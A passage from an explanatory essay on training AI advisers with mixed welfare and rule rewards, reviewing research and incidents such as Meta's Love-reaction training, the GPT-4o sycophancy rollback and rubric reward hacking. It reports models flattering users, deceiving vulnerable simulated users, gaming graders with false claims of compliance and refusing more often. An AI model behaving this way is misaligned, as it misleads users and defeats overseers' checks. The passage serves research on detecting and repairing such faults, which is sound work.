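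The effect was weaker with a second filter. With ShieldGemma in place of Llama Guard, and Beaver ranking the answers, violations rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Again, the increase came entirely from violations that outscored safe answers.

### From selecting answers to training an adviser

These experiments chose among answers from a fixed model, but theory gives some reason to expect training to behave similarly. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, in a simplified setting, choosing the best of many samples comes close to the ideal result of training under a limit on KL divergence.

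We can also apply the formula for ideal training with a KL penalty to the simulation's numbers. If the filter removes every rejected answer, violations make up 2.2% of the trained model's answers when β is 1, 5.0% when it is 0.5 and 83% when it is 0.25. Weakening the KL penalty by lowering β therefore has much the same effect as taking more samples.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a common formula, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, for the KL divergence from the reference model when the best of n samples is chosen. The formula gives a divergence of about 4.5 for 256 samples and about 8.0 for 8,192. In the earlier odds example, the adviser that broke the rule in 82% of its answers falls between these, at about 6.5. This comparison is rough because the paper also shows that the formula can be far from the exact value.

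Real training may be better or worse than these calculations suggest. It repeatedly changes the model in response to the scores, and Wachi and colleagues think that searches guided this way could amplify a filter's mistakes more strongly, though they haven't tested it. Their rules concerned harmful content rather than honesty, their reward models didn't measure anyone's welfare, and the classifier that identified violations also makes mistakes.

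For an adviser, the danger depends on whether violations are unusually common among the accepted answers with the highest welfare scores. Suppose the grader accepts 10,000 answers, of which 20 mislead the user. The overall violation rate is only 0.2%, but if 15 of those 20 are among the 100 answers with the highest welfare scores, the rate in that group is 15%, and training pushes the model towards answers like those.

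Flattering half-truths could plausibly produce this pattern. Language models are poor at noticing omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated advice more highly when it endorsed what they had done. A W based on users' reactions could therefore be highest for answers whose faults the grader tends to miss. As the simulation shows, the half-truths wouldn't need to score better on average if enough of them scored very highly.

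But this is a guess about how two kinds of error coincide, and no published study appears to have measured it for honesty and welfare. If W is based on outcomes years later, it might give half-truths low scores, because people eventually discover what the adviser left out. Ranking by welfare would then favour honest answers even when the grader missed the dishonest ones, much as Skywork reduced violations that Llama Guard had accepted.

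### Limiting how far the model can move

Amplification requires the model to move far from the reference model, so a developer can reduce amplification by restricting that movement. The KL penalty restricts it only weakly for rare answers. In the odds example with a welfare advantage of 2, the share of accepted violations grows about 4,000-fold, but KL divergence is based on the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 8.3.

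The chi-squared divergence, a related measure based on the ratio itself, is about 3,300 in this example, compared with a KL divergence of 6.5. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that KL is too weak to stop a model from exploiting a reward learned from a fixed set of human comparisons. They prove stronger guarantees for a method that uses the chi-squared divergence.

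The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing an answer whose score is 1,000 points too high. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds a full point to the average reward but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If the probability of errors fell exponentially with their size, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1.

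A W limited to between 0 and 1 can't contain errors of this kind. Kwa and colleagues also found that the reward models they tested were consistent with lighter tails. However, their guarantee for light tails assumes that the errors are unrelated to an answer's true quality, which they doubt is true in practice. That assumption would be false for an adviser if flattery both misled users and inflated W. The simulation by Wachi and colleagues used ordinary bell-shaped errors, so amplification doesn't depend on extreme tails.

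Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on amplification that doesn't depend on the number of samples. Let κ be the share of violations among the reference model's accepted answers, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence from those answers. The final share of violations, P, then satisfies

$$|P - \kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

They call this approach coverage control, because a low C means the final choice still covers most of what the reference model would have written. If C is 5 and κ is 0.02%, violations can't exceed 2.9%. With the same C and a κ of 1%, the limit rises to 21%, so the protection depends heavily on the grader.

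The researchers tested a sampling method that penalizes chi-squared divergence. In the simulation, it kept violations between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size, far below the formula's limit of 34%. With a much weaker penalty, violations reached 15.2% at 8,192 samples. In the language-model test with Skywork, however, the method produced more violations than choosing the highest-scoring answer did (8.7% compared with 6.8%), because Skywork's ranking favored safe answers and the penalty reduced the ranking's influence.

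Coverage control also can't remove violations that the grader accepts. If C is 1, the final share of violations is exactly κ. If the grader never catches half-truths, a model that stays close to its reference will keep writing them about as often as before. To reduce κ, the developer has to improve or refresh the grader, or start from a more honest model.

The same inequality also limits good answers, because it doesn't depend on whether an answer breaks a rule. If only 1% of the reference model's accepted answers tell the truth and offer a plan, the trained adviser can give such answers at most 21% of the time when C is 5. A developer who wants the adviser to learn a rare but valuable way to help people must let it move further from the reference model, which also gives it more room to exploit the grader's mistakes.

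## What happened when mixed rewards were used on chatbots

Calculations and simulations suggest how a second reward might weaken compliance with a rule, but they don't show what happens in a real chatbot. Companies and researchers have published several similar cases, in which they trained chatbots for users' approval, a warm style or good character. None of these chatbots was trained on anyone's later welfare, and not all were trained with anything like a rule grade (R), so each case is only partial evidence of what mixing the two rewards would do.

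### Meta's reward for Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta's researchers trained a chatbot to earn more of these reactions. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so the researchers first trained a model to predict how likely an answer was to get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction was strongly correlated (0.95) with the change in Love reactions during live tests.

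The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version live on about a million prompts from users, and separately scored its answers to fixed sets of prompts for helpfulness and safety:

| Result | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
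|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers that broke safety rules | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller rise in Love reactions is uncertain. A million prompts produced about 1,000 Love reactions without the Love reward and about 1,100 with a weight of 0.1, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 1% to 19%. The 28% rise is much more certain, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

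The researchers reported that the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The score has no natural zero, so these percentages show little more than that the larger weight reduced helpfulness more. The live test counted only Love reactions, so it can't show whether users received more unsafe answers. The researchers claim in the paper's introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which overstates their own results.

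### Goodbyes and refusals

People often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. With a Love weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason, in one case turn after turn to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. A chatbot trained this way might have cheerfully said goodbye to the novelist instead of asking about her savings.

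The answers also became more cheerful, but their length barely changed. Love reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, so the reward had some of its largest effects in conversations similar to personal advice.

Predicted hearts would have two serious faults as a welfare score (W). The prediction model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it might score a comforting lie as highly as an equally comforting truth. It also scored some valid refusals too low, because people seldom give a heart to an answer that refuses their request. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of the model's training data, but the bias barely changed. They kept most of the data and relied on the safety reward to correct the chatbot's behaviour.

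That reward could do so only indirectly, because each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts. The safety reward scored answers to prompts written to provoke harm, and the Love reward scored answers to prompts from ordinary users. If an adviser were trained this way, the honesty grader might never score an answer to the novelist, so honest habits learned from other prompts would have to carry over to hers.

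For future work, the researchers suggest counting the Love score only when an answer also scores highly on helpfulness, instead of mixing the rewards by weight. They expect this gate to allow a goodbye when the user is ready to leave and to discourage pointless ones, but they did not test it. The gate would also need a safety condition, since a harmful answer can be helpful to the person who asked for it.

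*SAGE* (2026) offers some evidence about gates on a live system. Over eight cycles, the researchers improved a mental health chatbot by rewriting its instructions, without changing its parameters. Automated gates screened the new versions, and clinical experts reviewed each one before any user saw it. In the versions they adopted, safety violations stayed at or below 0.04% of messages and sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%, with no systematic rise in violations. These results are encouraging, but new instructions probably change a model less than new training does. An automated detector also counted the violations, so the rates leave out any it missed.

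### Did Love reactions erode safety?

Meta's experiment includes the comparison that the definition of erosion requires, because the three versions differed only in the weight on Love reactions. Safety violations were 1.4 percentage points higher with a weight of 0.1 and 1.3 points higher with a weight of 0.3. If those differences are real, rewarding Love reactions eroded compliance with the safety rules.

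However, the paper gives no margin of error for these figures. In a test with 1,000 independent answers per version, chance alone would produce a gap of 1.4 points or more about a third of the time. Tripling the weight on the Love reward also left the violation rate almost unchanged. If training had been trading compliance for Love reward, the larger weight should have led to more violations.

Another possible explanation is that optimizing for Love reactions leaves less capacity for improving helpfulness and safety, as the researchers point out. If training effort is proportional to the weights, safety's share falls from 30% to 27% when the Love weight is 0.1, and to 23% when it is 0.3. Any third aim, even a harmless one, would then reduce safety somewhat.

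Both explanations count as erosion, but they need different fixes. More safety training could solve the problem if safety training had too small a share of the effort, but it might not be enough if the other reward favours violations. A fourth version, trained with an unrelated reward at the same weight, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

The safety rules were about harmful content rather than honesty, and hearts measure approval, not welfare. A reward for measured welfare might therefore conflict with the rules less often than a reward for hearts, or in different conversations.

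### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

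OpenAI rewards its chat models for several things at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Since users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, the company thinks the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

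Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes like these can pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose the truth with a plan earns 0.10 more total reward than the half-truth. A ratings reward that gives the half-truth an extra 0.06 leaves the truth ahead, and so does any other single change that favors the half-truth by 0.06. With both changes, the half-truth leads by 0.02.

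The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

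The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ones. A developer would repeat the mistake by training an adviser on W and then using W to decide whether the adviser was ready.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

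The update fits the pattern of erosion well but is weak evidence for it. The primary reward had a role like R's, at least for flattery, which OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discourage. The ratings reward had the role of W. But OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment", and its account doesn't include the reward weights, the rate of sycophantic answers, or a comparison with the same update without the ratings reward. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

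### After the rollback

In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the reward closer to W, though people can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who never tells them anything unwelcome.

OpenAI later trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly, according to the company's description quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive: Basic Facts, Benchmarks and the Model Card*. It scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations typical of real use, and made that score part of the reward. The rule against sycophancy therefore had its own term in the reward and no longer depended on a general reward that happened to discourage flattery.

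Users' accounts differ on whether a chatbot's flattery leaves people worse off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users wrote about sycophancy in ChatGPT. One person could no longer tell what was real after realizing that the chatbot had been sycophantic. Others defended its affirming style, and one argued that validation had improved another user's mental health. People who post about their experiences may not be typical, and they can be wrong about what helped them, but their accounts are a reason not to assume that every affirming answer does harm.

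The harm may also fall on a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

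Averages like Meta's safety figures could easily hide such behaviour, and Meta's safety prompts were not ordinary conversations with lonely or distressed people. The experiment used simulated users, which limits what it can show about real ones, but it confirms that training on approval can produce targeted deception without anyone asking for it.

### Warmth with no rule to protect accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Oxford researchers Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier style by itself makes a model less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer tone while keeping its meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

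The researchers gave the original and warm models questions with known answers, and compared how often they were wrong:

| Subject of the questions | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm false beliefs.

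The average increase of 7.4 percentage points is safer to quote than the study's larger headline figures. Its abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the results for the Oxford Internet Institute, describe the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different measure. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% has dropped 10 percentage points but is 12.5% less accurate.

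To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so training on these conversations did not in itself make models much less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

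Ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates. A grader that checked only for harmful content would have found nothing wrong. But the refusal result may not hold in general. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training also makes it easier to trick models into producing harmful output.

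The Oxford study shows the conflict that a rule grade would have to withstand, but it can't show erosion, because its models learned from examples, with neither a welfare reward nor a rule grade. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the rewriting had worked as intended, yet models trained on the full set made more mistakes. Similarly, rewarding answers that are both kind and honest might teach an adviser to choose kindness when it can't be both.

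Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they tested neither approach. Most of their questions had clear answers, which questions about personal advice often lack. In a smaller test on personal advice, they found early evidence that warm models affirm users more often when they shouldn't.

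### Training for good traits

An experiment at OpenAI supports the opposite conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and attention to delayed effects. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, so the reward was much like R, although some of the traits also concern people's welfare.

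The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and the company's usual data for the other 95%. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety, health advice and similar matters. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

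Sixteen of the evaluations used real conversations, with measures to protect users' privacy. The model improved on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. The gains therefore extend beyond artificial tests, but they seem smaller in ordinary use.

In one further experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. In another, the researchers kept the conversations from all the subject areas but rewarded general helpfulness. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven of the ten under the trait reward. So the benefit came from what the researchers rewarded, and showing the model difficult conversations was not enough.

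Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats, and from 7% to 40% in an evaluation of emotional reliance, where users depend heavily on the chatbot. An adviser that refused so often would avoid many violations but fail to help many of the people who needed it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, to separate refusals from better answers. The model with trait training scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. Its truthfulness score, for example, rose from 0.377 to 0.544. But the two models scored almost the same on avoiding deceptive reasoning and scheming, so refusals may explain more of the improvement in those areas.

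The experiment shows that a small amount of rule-based reward can improve behaviour widely while most of the training serves other aims. It doesn't test for erosion, because the researchers varied the trait training and not a welfare reward. It's also not known whether, or how strongly, the ordinary data that made up 95% of the training data worked against the traits.

### Resistance to later training

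When the researchers instructed the trained model to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The score of the model without trait training fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded about equally well to instructions to give careful medical help, so trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

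They also trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and measured how much their scores fell:

| Evaluation | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health conversations with clinicians | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

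Trait training may not account for all of the protection. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the usual 95% of the data might have provided some or even most of it. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary for this reason.

The protection was also weakest where the harmful training applied directly. On average, the model with trait training lost only 0.07 less than the comparison model on the two health evaluations, but 0.26 less on the three broader ones. Training on a welfare score would apply directly to an adviser's answers to people like the novelist, so the health results are probably the better guide to how well earlier honesty training would hold up. Deliberate training on bad advice is a harsher test than a welfare score that only sometimes favours a half-truth, but training on a welfare score could last much longer.

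## Testing a training run for erosion and repairing it

Meta's comparison of three chatbots with different weights on Love reactions shows the basic design of a test for erosion. To run such a test on an adviser, a developer must decide how to vary the welfare score (W), who will grade the answers and how many to grade.

### Training matched runs

The developer trains several copies of the same model on the same messages, for the same number of steps and with the same rule grade (R), and changes only the weight on W. In one run, that weight is zero, which gives the baseline for measuring erosion.

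A plain gate makes this awkward. It rewards nothing except W, so with the weight at zero, every answer earns the same and the model learns nothing. The partial-credit formula avoids this problem if the developer adds a welfare weight c:

$$r = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ 1 + cW & \text{if } R \ge 0.8 \end{cases}$$

The runs might then use values of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for c. If violations rise steadily with c, the welfare score is probably the cause. It could still be the cause if violations are about equally common at every value above zero, because when every answer in a group passes, dividing by the group's spread cancels c. Setting c to 0.25 then changes the model as much as setting it to 1.

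### Grading the checkpoints

During each run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and has each one answer the same test messages. The training grader scores the answers, and so does at least one grader that the developer never uses in training. Human experts, who also take no part in training, check a sample.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded checkpoints this way while training models on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another company scored the same answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it was too expensive for training but affordable for occasional tests.

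Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three language-model judges from different companies. They counted credit given by the training grader as an error only if all three judges rejected it, so the error rates they reported for it are probably too low. Neither team had human experts grade the checkpoints. An honesty test needs human experts because language-model judges share weaknesses, such as failing to notice omissions.

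For each checkpoint, the developer plots four figures:

- **True violations:** the share of answers that break a rule, according to the held-out graders and experts.
- **Training grade:** the average R from the training grader.
- **False-pass rate:** the share of true violations that the training grader accepts.
- **Margin:** the average R minus the pass mark.

### Reading the plots

If the training grade holds steady or rises while true violations increase, the model is exploiting the grader. In the main medical run by Yang, Guo and colleagues, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have started to fall while the training judge's rose.

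Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the model had gained credit for since the previous checkpoint. With a weak training grader on medical questions, the panel rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% later. With a strong grader, it rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

In both experiments, models exploited the grader when trained on a rubric alone, without a second reward. The zero-weight run tests for this. If violations rise just as much in that run, the grader or rubric needs repair, but the welfare score has not caused erosion.

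When the training grade falls while true violations rise, the grader is detecting the violations, but the exchange rate is too low, so the model gains more from W than it loses on R.

A shrinking margin gives an earlier warning. In the example of drift under a gate, rule grades averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the pass mark was 0.8. If the average slips to 0.88, the share of failing answers rises only from 0.04% to 0.4%. Detecting that rise takes nearly 3,000 answers per run, while detecting the fall in the average takes about 35. The developer should also calculate the margin from a held-out grader's scores, since a model that exploits the training grader can increase its apparent margin while misleading more people.

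To check that the plots would reveal a problem, a developer can introduce one deliberately in a small trial run, for example by making the training grader accept any answer that praises the user. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to a grader to study how they lead to reward hacking, along with an automated detector.

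### How many answers to grade

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of graded answers needed from each run is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99 + 0.02\times0.98)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

The developer would expect about 23 violations in one run and 46 in the other. With 500 answers per run, the chance of detecting the rise would be only about 26%.

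This formula assumes that the answers are independent, so each should respond to a different message. It also assumes perfect grading. If the held-out grader catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, the two runs will appear to have violation rates of 2.8% and 3.6%, and the developer will need about 7,900 answers from each. Experts can reduce the number of answers needed by reviewing the flagged ones, of which there would be about 64 and 82 in samples of 2,300. They should also review some unflagged answers to find violations the grader missed.

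Grading more answers doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. When Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated one run with the same settings, its average score was 23.1% instead of 26.2%. A developer should therefore train more than one copy at each welfare weight.

### Rare and serious violations

Random samples often miss rare violations. If one answer in 10,000 encourages someone to stop taking essential medication, a sample of 2,300 has only a 21% chance of containing one. Even if the sample contains none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 770.

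Violations may also be common in a small group of conversations. Suppose training on W raises the violation rate from 1% to 11% in a group that makes up 2% of conversations, and leaves it at 1% everywhere else. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%. By the same formula, detecting that rise would take about 43,000 answers per run, while detecting the rise within the group would take about 85 answers from that group.

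To find such groups, the developer can have a model write an honest answer and a misleading but comforting one to each of many messages, then score both on W. The developer should test the messages where the misleading answer outscores the honest one by the most. The tests should include simulated users who are lonely, distressed or easily led, since models can learn to deceive only vulnerable users. The developer should report these results separately, because they don't show how often violations occur in ordinary use.

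### Matching the repair to the cause

Each repair addresses a particular fault and has its own costs:

| What the plots show | Likely cause | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grade falls and violations rise, compared with the zero-weight run | Exchange rate too low | Higher rule weight, or a gate | Lost welfare, more refusals |
| Training grade holds and violations rise | Grader exploitation | Stronger or retrained grader | Expense, new grading errors |
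| The same pattern in the zero-weight run | Faulty grader or rubric | Grader or rubric repair, dropped criteria | Weaker enforcement if essential criteria are dropped |
| Margin shrinks, with few violations so far | Drift towards the pass mark | Stricter pass mark | Good advice rejected |
| Violations cluster where welfare predictions disagree | Errors in W | Discounting of uncertain rewards | Unusual good advice discouraged |
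| Held-out results improve, then worsen | Too much training | Earlier stopping | Later gains lost |

A higher rule weight can encourage refusals, as strict priority does. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, try to avoid overcaution by requiring each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cut in violations. If the best available update would cut violations by 1 percentage point, a setting of 0.7 requires a cut of at least 0.7 points and lets the update otherwise raise the reward. They prove that an idealized version still reaches zero violations where that is possible. They tested the method on simulated robots, whose violations software can measure directly. An adviser's developer should plot refusals and W alongside violations when raising the rule weight.

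A stricter pass mark works only if the grader recognizes the violations. With a mark of 0.92, the truth with a plan (R = 0.90) fails and the blunt truth (0.95) passes, so the highest welfare score among passing honest answers drops from 0.60 to 0.40. If the grader misses the omission in the half-truth, that answer gets a rule grade of 1.00, and raising the mark would remove the best honest answer while leaving the half-truth as the winner.

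### Repairing the grader or the rubric

A stronger grader can help considerably. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one.

A developer can also retrain the existing grader. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a model that learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. Retraining the grader raised its agreement with human labels from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also added two criteria for detecting such tricks, and report that the problem disappeared. The same repair may work less well for half-truths, because a missing fact is harder to recognize than a false claim of success.

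After retraining, the same R may no longer mean the same thing. Shan and Shao propose regrading a fixed set of answers and calling for a human audit if the new scores correlate too weakly with the old ones. Nobody has validated this measure. It also can't detect a model exploiting an unchanged grader, because that grader will give the fixed answers about the same scores whatever the model learns.

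Even an accurate grader can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. After medical training with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, while 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. They suggest that this imbalance caused the decline but have not tested this. An honesty rubric should put substantial weight on avoiding false and misleading statements.

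The attack-and-repair method in *Rubric Armor* can find some of these gaps before training. Yang and colleagues trained three models with the repaired rubrics and got the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The method needs many model calls for each rubric, and its judge's mistakes can end up in the new criteria. Repairs based on faults that were only suspected did worse than the original rubrics on one test, perhaps because they penalized good answers.

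### Dropping criteria at random

Fixed rubrics are easier to exploit because a trick that satisfies a criterion earns credit at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues removed a random share of the criteria at each step, using the same remaining criteria for every answer to a message. They call this rubric dropout. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for their largest model, averaged over late training except in the last row:

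| Training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| About 60% dropped | 27.7% | – |
| No dropout, best checkpoint | 31.2% | 67.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because nearly every figure comes from one training run. On medical questions, a smaller model scored 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the criteria dropped, but a repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1%.

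If several criteria repeat the same requirement, a model can still be rewarded for the same trick after one of them is dropped. When each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, three near-copies are all dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which generally gave better results.

Dropout could be dangerous for an adviser with a gate. On a step without the omission criterion, the half-truth would earn a perfect rule grade and win on welfare. The researchers mention that certain criteria could be exempt from dropout, but they didn't test this. Their method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would have no effect on the novelist's three-part rubric.

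### Discounting uncertain rewards

If the errors are in W, the developer can reduce the reward when estimates of W disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses the formula

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

where μ is the average estimate, σ_m measures disagreement between models and σ_h disagreement between human raters. The developer sets λ, α and β (which is unrelated to the KL penalty here). Suppose α is 1, λ is 3 and there are no human raters. If the models disagree by 0.30 about the comforting lie and by 0.05 about the truth with a plan, their welfare scores fall from 0.95 and 0.60 to 0.50 and 0.52. The truth with a plan now wins.

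In a simple grid game with misleading rewards, this method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, but the average reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Singha explains that avoiding the traps was meant to lower the reward. Still, reaching the real goal is worth 10 points, so the low score may also mean the system often failed to reach it. The experiments used simulated human raters and did not involve language models.

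Discounting could discourage an adviser from giving good advice to people whose situations are rare in the data. It also doesn't help when every predictor makes the same mistake, as they might if they all learned from flattered users.

### Stopping earlier

In the dropout experiments, stopping at the best checkpoint would have given higher scores than using dropout and training to the end. The best score is slightly inflated because choosing among many checkpoints favours lucky results, but the gap on science questions was about 10 points. A tighter limit on how far the model moves from its starting point, such as coverage control, could have a similar effect.

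Early stopping gives up any later gains in welfare, and the developer has to know when to stop. If the developer uses a held-out grader to choose checkpoints, that grader is no longer held out, so the final test needs a different grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the gap narrows, because the model becomes more likely to give such answers without the rubric. In four runs, the narrowest gap came within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score usually peaked near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. The researchers haven't tested this signal with a welfare reward.

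### Erosion through people's decisions

People can weaken the rules too. Suppose the gate is working well, but a colleague reports that lowering the pass mark from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise average welfare. The novelist's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 because the half-truth would pass. If the developer agrees to the change, violations will increase because a person acted on the welfare score. Developers can also let good figures outweigh other warnings, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

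Small increases in rule violations may be hard to notice one at a time. If violations rise over three releases from 1% to 1.3%, 1.7% and then 2.2%, a test with 2,300 answers per release has at most about a 23% chance of detecting any given step, but about a 90% chance of detecting the whole rise from 1% to 2.2%. The developer should therefore compare each release with the original baseline as well as with the previous release.

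Fixing limits in advance makes it harder to loosen them gradually. Before training, the developer can write down the pass mark, the highest acceptable violation rate, the test that will measure it and what will happen if a run exceeds it. Wagner and colleagues warn that an allowance for violations can become just another setting to tune, when it should define what is acceptable.

The developer should also log every change to a rule, weight, grader or limit, along with the reason, the person who approved it and the welfare figures that person had seen. A reviewer can then check whether the developer relaxed the rules each time welfare figures looked promising.

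### When the rule is at fault

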